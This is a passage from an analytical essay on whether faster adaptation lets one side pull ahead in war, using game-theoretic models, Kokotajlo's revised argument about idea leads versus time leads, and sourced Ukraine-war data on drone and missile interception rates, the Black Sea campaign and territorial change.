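A game from computer security gives another result without a sharp threshold. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models a hacker and a defender who compete for control of a system. Either can seize control at any time by moving, but neither knows who has control until they move. If both move at regular intervals with random starting times, the faster player has control for 1 − s/(2f) of the time, where s and f are the slower and faster players' rates of moves. Equal speeds give each player 50%, while a player who is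 twice as fast gets 75% and one who is four times as fast gets 87.5%. As in the weapons example, these shares stay the same if both players double their speed. The faster player never reaches 100%, because every move by the slower player takes control back at once.

Costs can still produce an abrupt change in this game. Suppose that the faster player moves every five weeks, and that each move costs the slower player the value of three weeks of control. A move made at a random point in the five weeks wins two and a half weeks of control on average, which is less than it costs, so the slower player does best to stop moving. An army can't leave a war so easily, but it might stop developing a type of weapon that the enemy always counters before the weapon has repaid its cost.

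In the second row of the weapons table, both sides double their speed. A still has an advantage half the time, but each advantage lasts three weeks instead of six. If A needs four weeks to assemble troops for an attack after seeing that a new weapon works, it previously had two weeks to use the advantage and now has none. Faster adaptation on both sides could therefore make breakthroughs rarer even if the balance between them stays the same.

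### Improvements and weeks

A lead measured in ideas and a lead measured in clock time can move in opposite directions when everyone speeds up. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo overlooked this in a 2019 essay arguing that one AI project could keep a technological lead long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), even if AI progress was fairly gradual. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, January 2021) withdrew a central part of the argument because it had confused the two kinds of lead.

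The correction uses a small model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it already has. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. Suppose ideas double every year, and the leader has 200 while the follower has 100. A year later they have 400 and 200. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still one year behind.

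Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, the second three seconds behind the first. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the first is 13.5 metres ahead when the second enters the ramp and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

Projects also use ideas that are available to everyone. If the leader takes 90% of its new ideas from public sources, most of its acceleration comes from ideas the follower can use too. The lead then grows slightly in ideas but shrinks in time. For example, a lead of 100 ideas equals a year when the follower gains 100 ideas a year. If public discoveries raise the follower's pace to 1,000 a year and the lead grows to 110, it equals only about 40 days.

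In a drone war, both armies buy commercial motors, cameras and radio chips, so both benefit when these parts improve. General-purpose AI models could become another shared source of improvement if both sides can use them.

The gap equation gives a similar result, most strikingly in the runaway case. With feedback at 12% and copying at 10%, A is 7.6 improvements ahead after one year and 29 after two, but its clock-time lead grows only from about seven and a half weeks to just under nine. The lead never exceeds about nine weeks, because B copies a tenth of a growing gap and so becomes very fast itself. In the original example, without feedback or copying, a lead of only 8.7 improvements after two years amounts to a full year of clock time. In the runaway case, the clock-time lead stays small only if B can keep copying at the same rate, which is doubtful for the reasons given above.

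Both measures matter in war. A reader asked whether the power to win would depend on the idea lead rather than the clock-time lead, and Kokotajlo replied that it might, calling the original model "a bit janky". In a single battle the idea lead probably matters more, since soldiers facing 29 unfamiliar weapons are in trouble even if their own side could field all of them in nine weeks. The clock-time lead matters more if the attacker needs months to capture territory with its better weapons.

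### Can the faster side beat a stronger one?

In *The Quick and the Dead* (Hudson Institute, March 2026), Clark, Crone and Patt argue that the side that adapts faster between engagements can win decisively, even against an enemy with more firepower and better equipment. Under their concept, Adaptation in Contact, a military collects data whenever it meets the enemy, uses the data to change its software, tactics and equipment, and distributes the tested changes before the enemy can react. Their main example is Ukraine's naval drones, whose makers kept changing the hulls, payloads and steering software after each engagement, until a small force had denied Russia's Black Sea Fleet the open water. Daniel Patt is also the source of the Excalibur figures.

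The executive summary states that the study demonstrates the claim analytically, but it does not include the model's equations or assumptions. It also does not specify how much faster the weaker force has to be or how much firepower its speed can offset. Bryan Clark did not describe the model either in an April 2026 interview on *From the Crow's Nest*, "Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare."

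A classic model of combat gives some idea of what such a result would require. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a case where every unit on each side destroys enemy units at a constant rate. A side's fighting strength is then the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If an army is outnumbered two to one, its units must therefore be four times as effective as the enemy's to match its strength.

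Suppose A is the smaller army and each improvement in its lead makes its units 10% more effective. Under Lanchester's law, A needs a lead of about 14.5 improvements to make up for being outnumbered two to one. That takes almost three and a half years in the straight-line case and about 75 weeks with feedback at 12%. If B copies at 10% and A has no feedback, the lead stops at 0.8 improvements, enough to offset an enemy army only 4% larger. The law assumes that all units fight at once, which favours the larger army, so a smaller force that can choose where to fight might need a smaller lead, but it still has to survive until its lead is big enough.

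The Hudson claim is therefore quite possible, but it depends on how quickly the enemy copies and counters, and the summary gives no figures for either. One published simulation supports the general idea. *Beyond the Battlefield* (Dutta, 2026) models the war over Ukraine's infrastructure, in which attackers damage power stations and data centres while defenders repair them. Both sides learn from the previous round, choosing targets or repairs that worked. Over long runs, the speed of adaptation affected the state of the infrastructure more than starting strength did, and the side that adapted faster gained a lasting edge.

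However, attackers and repair crews do different jobs, so they can copy little from each other. In the gap equation, d is therefore close to zero, and we would expect the faster side to keep a lasting edge. The simulation also leaves out foreign aid, sanctions and morale. Its results apply less well to drones and jammers, because both armies use similar equipment and can study what they capture.

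The Hudson study's strongest claim is that the first military to build the infrastructure for rapid adaptation could gain a "potentially insurmountable" advantage. Copying could also erode that advantage, because, as Clark and colleagues point out, cloud computing, AI and digital manufacturing are available all over the world. They answer that organisations are harder to copy than technology. Every major European power had railways in the nineteenth century, but only Prussia organised its army to exploit them.

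Clark's account of the war in Ukraine gives less reason to expect a decisive result. In an interview with From the Crow's Nest, Clark said that Ukraine at first adapted faster than Russia, and that the war is now at a stalemate partly because the Russians have started to adapt too. Clark also expects the spread of technology to make wars longer and harder to decide. A faster side could still win decisively, consistent with this account, if that happens only when its enemy fails to learn how to adapt. The Russian army at first discouraged honest reports of failure, but it learned to adapt during the war.

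## How long did each advantage last in the contest over Ukraine's air defences?

Ukraine's Air Force publishes how many long-range drones and missiles Russia launches and how many Ukraine stops. The share stopped, or interception rate, is a running measure of which side is ahead. Nobody has a similar measure for the contest between drones and jammers at the front. Large raids of propeller-driven Shaheds lowered the rate for up to 15 months. Jet-powered Gerans lowered it again in the summer of 2026, and Ukraine recovered much of the loss in about five months, though this was expensive. Ukraine has recovered much less against ballistic missiles whose flight paths Russia changed in 2025.

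### What counts as an interception

Ukraine supplies both the launch counts and the interception counts, and it has reasons to shade them in either direction, because high interception rates reassure civilians and low ones support requests for more missiles. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XI*, Welsch compares an attack database with one kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and reports a difference of only 1.6% over more than two years. But Welsch's launch records come from the Ukrainian Air Force, so the agreement is a weak test of the Air Force's counting.

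The share of drones that Ukraine stops depends on how it counts those that disappear from radar. On one night in November 2024, Russia sent 89 drones, of which Ukraine shot down 36 and listed another 48 as lost, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine downs 36 Russian drones, 48 “lost from radar”*. The rate was 40% without the lost drones and 94% with them. A drone can vanish from radar because jamming sent it off course, it crashed, or it was a decoy that ran out of fuel. In 2026, official statements usually combined jammed drones with those shot down, so more jamming or more decoys could raise the rate without any improvement in shooting. The trend is probably more reliable than any single figure, as long as the Air Force keeps counting in the same way.

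### Mass raids and what they cost to stop

In November 2023 Russia launched about 75 Shaheds in one night, then a record, mainly at Kyiv. Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s air defenses destroyed 71 out of 75 enemy kamikaze drones overnight* reported that Ukraine shot down 71 of them. Mobile fire groups, crews with machine guns and light cannon on vehicles, made almost 40% of the kills. Ukraine could already shoot down Shaheds, and Russia next increased the number it launched.

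By July 2025 Russia was launching almost 6,300 long-range drones a month, or about 200 a day. Many were decoys (38% in November), but a crew that cannot tell a decoy from a Shahed has to use ammunition on both. The interception rate fell from 87% in September 2025 to 80% in October, when 1,077 drones got past the defences.

Ukraine could not afford to close that gap with missiles. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), downing a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs less than one twenty-fifth as much as downing it with a Western missile. Welsch reports that the manufacturer of the Sting interceptor estimates its success rate against propeller-driven Shaheds at 60 to 90%. Even at 60%, the interceptors used for each kill cost about a fifth as much as the Shahed.

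Ukraine had designs for interceptors long before it had many of them. Developers created the British-Ukrainian Octopus in 2024 and planned to start series production in February 2025, but bureaucratic and legal obstacles delayed it until mid-November. The Octopus therefore missed that summer and the bad month of October. Other models arrived sooner, and the council says that Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that interceptor crews flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March 2026 than in February.

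In May 2026 Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones, and Ukraine stopped 91.5% of them. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, calls this the best rate since February 2025. Russia launched about 40% more drones than in October, but the number that got through fell from 1,077 to 634, and the number of places hit fell from 979 to 458. The fall in places hit makes it less likely that the improvement only reflects a change in how the Air Force counts. Welsch credits both better coordination and the new interceptors, but the monthly totals don't show how much each contributed.

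Russia's advantage lasted about 15 months if we count from February 2025, when Ukraine last stopped as large a share of drones as it did in May 2026. Ukraine's recovery from the low point in October 2025 took seven months. The advantage was always partial, because Ukraine stopped four in five drones even in October, but almost 2,000 got through in October and November. By then Ukraine had lost about 70% of its electricity-generating capacity since 2022, though missiles did part of that damage.

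Russia tried to restore the propeller drone's advantage. For example, Ukrainians found an air-to-air missile in a downed Shahed, meant for the aircraft that hunt these drones. These efforts made little difference overall, and Ukraine was still stopping about nine in ten of the propeller drones in the autumn of 2026. By then Russia had moved on to a different aircraft.

### Jet-powered Gerans

Ukrainian military intelligence reported in February 2025 that Russia was preparing to build a jet-powered drone, the Geran-3, and the first wreckage appeared in public that June. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time* (2025) reports that Ukrainian crews shot several down with Sting interceptor drones early on 30 November 2025, the first time interceptor drones had done so. The Geran-3 was supposed to reach 550–600 km/h, but at that speed it soon ran out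 of fuel. So it cruised at 300–350 km/h and accelerated only near the target or known air defences, and the lower cruising speed gave the interceptors a chance.

By September 2026 the jets were flying at around 400 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). An interceptor that flies at 300 km/h and starts 5 km behind its target would catch a propeller Shahed flying at 185 km/h in under three minutes, but it would never catch one of these jets. It could still attack a jet head-on, but the two would close at almost 200 metres per second, leaving the pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

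Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, by Harasym and colleagues' count. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman called the rise fivefold. The June figure is uncertain. The head of a Ukrainian defence industry association told Rozouvan that jets were about 15% of the drones launched that month, which would put the June total at only some 2,300 drones if 350 were jets, less than a third of May's total. The increase itself is clear enough. On 2 July, Euronews' *Russia steps up use of jet-powered drones against Ukraine* (2026) described the jets as beyond the reach of Ukrainian interceptors.

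| Period (2026) | Jets launched | Interception rate | Jets that got through, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | About 1,500 | 50–60% | 19–24 |
| September | 2,730 | 55%, or 71% on a second count | 41, or 27 |
| October | About 4,070 | 66% | 45 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77.4% | 36 |
| 28 November–4 December | About 1,170 | About 77% | 38 |

The summer rate of 50–60% comes from *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives the October rates of 66% for jets and 89% for propeller Shaheds. The number of launches is calculated from the 2,688 jet interceptions reported in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). The November figures come from a General Staff statement quoted in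 *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026). The last row is an estimate from rounded totals in *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (Ukrinform, 2026).

September has two rates because Ukrainian officials gave conflicting figures. President Zelensky said Ukraine had intercepted about 55% of 2,730 jet drones, or about 1,500, while the Defence Ministry counted 1,935 interceptions. If the ministry was right, the rate was already 71% in September and fell in October, so the recovery was less steady than it looks. Rates for single raids vary even more. On 30 September the Air Force reported stopping 84% of the jet drones in one daytime attack, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Weather, routes and targets all affect the rate, and a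 week in late November is a short sample.

Even so, most of the figures point to a real improvement against jets. If Ukraine had still been stopping only 55% of them in the week of 22–28 November, about 500 would have got through instead of 255. The combined interception rate for all drones doesn't show this progress because jets now make up a larger share of launches. The combined rate was 83% that week, below May's 91.5%, but almost six in ten of the drones launched were jets. If jets had made up 15% of launches, the same interception rate for each type would have produced a combined rate of 89%.

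The last column of the table is less encouraging, because more jets were getting through each day in late November than in July. Ukraine was intercepting a much larger share of them, but Russia was launching over three times as many. Muchitsch's claim that Ukraine erodes each new Russian advantage within months holds for the interception rate, but a higher rate does not make a power station safer if more drones reach it.

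Ukraine also achieved much of the recovery with expensive weapons. Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said on 6 December that F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet-powered drones shot down, and that air-to-air missiles for the fighters are in short supply (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If that share applied to the last full week of November, F-16s shot down about 350 jet drones in seven days. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, had argued in September that the jet drones threaten the cheap layer that keeps Ukraine's missile defences affordable, rather than defeating the missile defences themselves. The fighters' share of the kills supports that view. Drapatyi's figures are slightly more favourable than the staff's, at 80% or more against jet drones and 95 to 100% against ordinary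 Shaheds, depending on the weather.

A cheap countermeasure was already in development when the mass attacks began. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* that at least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered interceptors in early June, and that one of them had just shot down a propeller-driven Geran. Some interceptors carry infrared sensors, which can home in on a jet's hot engine. In October manufacturers were still training guidance software to help interceptors chase the jets, according to *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026). Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. The dates support this criticism, since Ukraine had a year between the first wreckage and the mass attacks. Russia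 needed that same year to get from its first jets to 1,500 a month, so even the side with the advantage was not moving especially fast.

How long Russia's jet-powered drones went without an effective answer depends on what counts as effective. About six months after the first wreckage was found, when Russia was still using few of the jets, Ukraine showed that an interceptor drone could hit one. Russia began using them in large numbers in July 2026, and Ukraine took about five months from then to stop more than three in four. By early December, Ukraine had still not matched its May 2026 rate of stopping nine drones in ten.

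Roughly 2,800 to 3,400 jets got through in July, September and October alone. The Shahed-238, the Iranian model for the Geran-3, carries a 50 kg warhead. If every jet that got through in October carried that much, the total was about 69 tonnes of explosive, as much as all the drones and missiles that got through in November 2025 carried. Some will have missed their targets, which included power stations, railways, telecom networks and grain exports. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) reports that a bombardment of Kyiv on the night of 20 August killed 15 people and that drones killed two more there the next day. The United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025, but that count covers every weapon, so the jets explain only part of the rise.

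### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile climbs under rocket power and then falls towards its target at several times the speed of sound. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's interception rate dropped significantly against both of Russia's main ballistic missiles, the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal. Welsch lists modified software that allows a steeper final dive and possibly quicker evasive turns, along with decoys and more missiles in each wave. A defending missile flies towards a predicted meeting point, so a late turn or a steeper dive can take the target out of its reach. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of the new flight paths from that of the decoys and larger waves.

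Ukraine intercepted about 15% of ballistic missiles in October 2025, about 30% in November, 17% in April 2026 and 26% in May. These percentages are rough. For November, Ukranews' *In November, air defense destroyed over 9,700 russian drones and missiles* (2025) lists 26 Kinzhals and Iskander-type missiles destroyed, which is 25% of the 106 that Welsch counted as launched, rather than 30%. Rates on single nights ranged from zero to 100%, partly because a night's attack may involve only a few missiles.

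The Defence Ministry reported intercepting only eight Iskander-type missiles in September 2026 and 11 in October, and no Kinzhals in either month. It did not say how many missiles Russia had launched. If Russia fired 60 to 75 ballistic missiles in October, about as many as it had been producing and using each month earlier in the year, Ukraine stopped 15 to 18% of them, no better than a year before.

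Quick, cheap changes helped Ukraine less against ballistic missiles because it had few cheap weapons to adapt. Interceptor drones are too slow to catch a ballistic missile, so Ukraine relies mainly on the American Patriot system and its PAC-3 missiles. Ukrainian engineers cannot redesign a PAC-3 in a workshop or order another 10,000, and the war between the United States and Iran used up a large share of the world's stock of such missiles. Russia's upgrade, by contrast, was partly software. Ukraine also gets less practice against ballistic missiles than against drones. In May 2026 it faced about 80 long-range drones for every ballistic missile, so crews wait much longer to find out whether a new method works against missiles.

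Electronic warfare is a partial exception. Kinzhals correct their course with signals from Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites, and a Ukrainian system called Lima sends them false coordinates. The Ukrainian unit Night Watch says it has repeatedly brought down Kinzhals electronically, in some cases up to 200 km from their targets. Ukraine can revise this sort of countermeasure quickly, but the low overall rates since then suggest that it has not solved the problem.

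By December 2026, Ukraine had therefore still not countered Russia's ballistic missile upgrade after at least 15 months. At 75 launches a month and an interception rate of one in five, about 60 missiles get through each month, carrying 24 to 30 tonnes of explosive in warheads of 400–500 kg. In November 2025, ballistic missiles made up less than 2% of the drones and missiles Russia launched but 46% of the explosive that got through. In May 2026, Ukraine intercepted drones at its highest rate in over a year, but the total explosive that got through still rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia had fired more missiles.

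## Has faster adaptation let either side pull steadily ahead?

If faster adaptation had let one side pull steadily ahead in the war as a whole, three things should have happened together. The enemy would have taken longer each year to counter that side's new weapons. It would have lost more and more soldiers, vehicles or ships for each one it destroyed, and it would not have regained the ground or sea it lost. Any one of these could have another cause, such as a shortage of recruits. One good season also proves little, because a gap can grow for months and then level off.

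### The Black Sea

The best evidence for a lasting lead comes from the war at sea. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, notes in a study of the campaign that Ukraine had no functioning fleet when the full-scale war began. Ukraine's first major success at sea came in April 2022, when missiles launched from shore sank the Russian cruiser Moskva. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn mistakenly credit a sea drone with that sinking.

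Sea drones came a few months later. They are small, fast boats steered remotely, and the early ones carried explosives into their targets. EurAsian Times' *“Bloody Nose” To Russian Navy In Black Sea* dates their first major attack to 29 October 2022, against warships at Sevastopol in Crimea. Another attack damaged the Kerch Bridge in July 2023. In early 2024, Magura drones sank a missile boat, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks.

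Russia hunted Ukraine's sea drones from the air, so Ukraine armed some of them with anti-aircraft missiles. One Magura shot down a helicopter, and in 2025 a newer version, the V7, shot down two Su-30 fighters. The V7 carries 650 kg of weapons and can stay at sea for up to a week, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Record Setting Naval Drones*. Horowitz and colleagues report that by 2026 sea drones were also launching small aerial drones, which put radar stations on shore at risk.

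According to an Atlantic Council commentary, these attacks helped break the Russian blockade of Ukraine's ports and drove most of the surviving fleet out of Crimea. *The Changing Military Balance in the Black Sea* (Frolova and Yakymiak, 2026) calls the fleet "functionally useless", but adds that keeping it so will take a long-term commitment. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council claims that nearly 90% of sea drones are effective in combat, and that they have cost Russia 20 times what Ukraine spent on them. It does not explain how it calculated either figure.

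Russia adapted to Ukraine's sea drones. It strengthened its harbour defences, and Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) describes Russian crews hunting the boats from ships as well as aircraft. In December 2025 the commander of Ukraine's Magura unit said Russian adaptation had limited major strikes. "Today, we've likely reached a plateau," the commander said in The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025).

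Ukraine then found other ways to hit vessels in port. An underwater drone hit a Russian submarine at its mooring that winter, according to The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea*. In August 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff reported hitting four warships in the port of Novorossiysk. BlackSeaNews' *Сили оборони уразили чотири військові кораблі росіян у Новоросійську* (2026) describes the operation as combining several kinds of weapon. Meanwhile, Russia is building its own sea drones. Its fleet was due to receive more than 150 in 2026, although Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s fleet is set to get 150 uncrewed vessels in 2026* says that sanctions are slowing the work. Zoria's *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (2026), citing the Ukrainian Navy, reports that Ukraine's Sargan 3000, which sank the patrol ship in July, had beaten two of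 the Russian boats by mid-November.

Ukraine's advantage at sea has therefore lasted about four years, much longer than most advantages on land. On 20 November 2026 a Ukrainian naval spokesman said that Russian warships had put to sea for the first time in half a year, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росія вперше за пів року вивела свої кораблі в Чорне море* (2026). Ukraine has denied the western Black Sea to Russian warships, but it has not made the area safe for its own trade. A week before the spokesman's statement, the Russian Defence Ministry announced that its drones had hit a cargo ship bound for the port of Chornomorsk, as Interfax's *Военные заявили об ударе по судну* (2026) reported.

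It is less clear that the lead kept widening. The plateau of 2025 suggests that the gap had levelled off until Ukraine introduced new kinds of attack. Other things also helped the lead last. Turkey closed the straits to warships in 2022, so Russia cannot bring in replacements from its other fleets, and a new warship takes years to build. Copying helps Russia less at sea than on land. Ukraine has few warships for Russian sea drones to attack, so Russia needs a countermeasure to the Magura rather than a copy of it.

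### The front in 2026

On land, the case for a Ukrainian lead rests mainly on events in 2026. In February Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this largely to "precise mass", meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. Ukraine built an estimated four million drones and ground robots in 2025 and was on course to build five to six million in 2026. Many now hit supply routes, radars and command posts 30 to 100 km behind the front. In June 2026 Horowitz and colleagues argued that Ukraine was fielding such weapons faster than Russia could develop effective countermeasures.

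Part of this campaign could reinforce itself. Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates the war from open sources, said in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* that Ukraine had attacked nearly 80 Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems in March and April. Each system Ukraine destroys makes the next raid easier, so that raid can destroy more of them. Glen warned that this could end in a "cascading failure". This feedback comes from the damage and does not depend on faster adaptation, since Ukraine could get it by flying the same drone every month. Russia can weaken it by moving its equipment. A Ukrainian drone operator said Russian depots that used to be 60 to 80 km behind the front had moved to 100 km or more, which protects the supplies but makes them harder to deliver.

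The territorial record is mixed. Even in April, amid Ukraine's spring successes, the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState counted a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) counted a small Russian loss in October, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), and a small Russian gain in November. Black Bird Group's analysts instead counted a larger Russian loss in November, according to Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP calculated the longer-term averages from ISW's data.

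| Period | Net change in Russian-held territory | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Gains of hundreds of km² a month | AFP, from ISW data |
| April 2026 | +141 km² | DeepState |
| May to November 2026 | About +10.5 km² a month | AFP, from ISW data |
| October 2026 | −27 km² | ISW |
| November 2026 | Just under +20 km² | ISW |
| November 2026 | −88 km² | Black Bird Group |
| September to November 2026 | −257 km² | Black Bird Group |

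ISW and Black Bird Group disagree even about whether Russia gained or lost ground in November, so a difference of a few dozen square kilometres in one month means little. But Russia's advance has almost stopped, and this change since 2025 is much too large to be explained by differences in counting. Ukraine has not begun to regain ground at a comparable rate. Russia holds about 19% of the country, or some 115,000 square kilometres. Even by the count more favourable to Ukraine, recovering that territory at the pace of September to November would take over a century.

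Ukraine's local successes also did not spread along the whole front. Its Operation Vivaldi pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 km near Lyman over several months, while Russia kept attacking the town of Dobropillia, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). In the last week of November, Ukraine gained no ground and Russia took about 14 square kilometres north and northeast of Kharkiv. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, still judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength, but was less sure that Ukraine held the initiative, and thought so in only two sectors.

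Russian losses rose, as would be expected if Ukraine's lead were widening. The Ukrainian defence minister put Russia's killed and seriously wounded at 35,203 in April, and the General Staff put them at 54,400 in October. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) gives the General Staff's November count as 68,104. These are one side's estimates of the other's losses, and Ukraine publishes no monthly count of its own losses, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio between the two sides' losses. Russia was also pressing a major offensive that autumn, and armies usually lose more people when they attack.

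### A lead that changed hands

A year earlier the trend favoured Russia. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia never surpassed Ukraine in drones but closed the gap for a while in 2025, which partly explains its advances that year. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale. In the summer of 2026, weeks after analysts described Ukraine's new advantage, Russia began sending jet-powered drones in large numbers.

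The lead in long-range attack drones has moved in both directions. Russia bought Shaheds from Iran in 2022, along with the technology to make them, while Ukraine had to develop its own drones almost from nothing and fell behind. By May 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russia with hundreds of drones at a time, and some were hitting a heavily defended refinery in Moscow. In late November they reached oil facilities more than 1,100 km from the border. Ukraine caught up through several separate programmes that produced different designs, not only by copying the Shahed, and some of these designs improved enough to get through Russian defences.

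In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, also finds Ukraine ahead in some areas and Russia in others. In Ukraine, hundreds of firms and volunteer groups work directly with front-line units. In Russia, the state chooses more of the designs and concentrates on mass-producing them. The Ukrainian method should produce more new ideas, while the Russian one may get a good idea to the whole army sooner. Which method counts as faster adaptation depends on whether one measures the time taken to produce the first working weapon or to supply it in large numbers.

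Bryan Clark, whose Hudson Institute study argues that a faster side can win decisively, attributes the stalemate partly to Russian adaptation. An Atlantic Council article in June 2026 likewise described Ukraine's drone advantage as temporary and reported signs that Russia was already adjusting to the mid-range strikes. Six months later Russia had still not recovered its earlier rate of advance, so Ukraine's advantage had not simply disappeared. But Ukraine had gained only a few hundred square kilometres, less than a steadily widening lead should have produced by then.

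### Whether adaptation made the armies better

Mick Ryan's *Adaptation War*, the 2025 study for SCSP, addresses this question. Ryan starts from the historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray's definition of military effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. By this standard, an army that wins only because it has many more soldiers is not especially effective. Ryan also distinguishes adaptation from effectiveness, since some new ideas are bad and some good ones never spread.

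Ryan's provisional answer is that adaptation has helped both armies, but Ukraine's more. Russia used its industry and a population almost four times Ukraine's to build a much larger army than it had in 2022, but gained little territory with it. Russia held about 7% of Ukraine before the full-scale invasion and had taken only another 12% by mid-2025, while suffering two to four times as many casualties as Ukraine, depending on the estimate. Ukraine had fewer people and factories, but Ryan thinks its innovations in drones, particularly at sea, significantly increased what it could do with those resources.

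This is a reasonable reading, but Ryan judges effectiveness mainly by results, and results have many causes. A defender with minefields and Western missiles would probably lose fewer people than an attacker even if both adapted at the same speed. Ryan's comparison also covers the whole period since 2022, so Ukraine could have gained more in total even if it pulled ahead in the first two years and Russia has been catching up since.

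### Running to stand still

One side's lead could also be growing even if the front line hardly moves. Under Lanchester's square law, a Russian army that grew by 10% a year against a Ukrainian army of constant size would become 21% stronger each year, so Ukraine's units would have to become 21% more effective each year to keep up. If each improvement in Ukraine's lead makes its units 10% more effective, as in the earlier example, Ukraine would have to extend its lead by two improvements a year just to keep the front line where it is.

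Ukraine can likewise advance without adapting any faster if Russia runs short of soldiers, and something like this seems to have happened in 2026. ISW reported in November that Russia was recruiting fewer soldiers than it was losing. Its drone forces had particular trouble recruiting. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that they had reached only 16% of their target in a four-month drive to recruit students. He also said that Russian infantry brigades had lost their own drone teams when Moscow centralised them. That loss resulted from Russia's own decision rather than a Ukrainian countermeasure.

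In early 2026, Russian forces also lost nearly all access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is very hard to jam. They had been using it for communications and to control long-range drones. Zagorodnyuk dates the restriction on Russia's long-range drones to February, the month in which Ukraine retook 200 square kilometres in five days. Lee called the loss of Starlink game-changing. Cutting off an enemy's communications is a kind of countermeasure, but this one depended on an American company, and Ukraine cannot repeat it every few weeks. No published analysis separates the effect of Russia losing Starlink from that of Ukraine's larger supply of drones.

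Funding also limits how far a side can pull ahead. In June a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that the country could build up to 20 million drones a year if its allies paid for them. Horowitz and colleagues put Ukraine's unused production capacity at $25 billion to $40 billion. Yet in the last week of November the European Union did not approve the loan on which Ukraine's 2027 budget depends, Jomini of the West reports, while President Putin signed a three-year budget that keeps defence at about a third of federal spending. Ukraine could lose its lead next year even if its engineers keep working at the same speed, because there may be no money to build what they design.

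Older weapons matter as well. Crispin Burke visited Ukraine in August 2026 and heard from analysts and senior officers that drones still support ground troops and armoured vehicles, which are mainly responsible for taking and holding ground. Some experts in his account, *August in Ukraine* (2026), say a modern tank can survive 10 to 20 hits from FPV drones. A side that improves its drones every week still needs infantry to occupy the ground the drones clear, and it cannot speed up raising and training infantry nearly as much as it can speed up drone development.

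Comparing the war at sea with the war on land can roughly separate these causes, because the same two countries fought both over the same years. At sea, Ukraine only had to keep Russian ships away, and Russia could not replace the ships it lost. On land, Ukraine has to put soldiers on the ground it wants back, and Russia has replaced most of its losses for years. This suggests that faster adaptation achieves the most against an enemy that is slow to replace its losses. But the two cases also differ in many other ways, including how well the target can hide.

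### The Battle of the Atlantic

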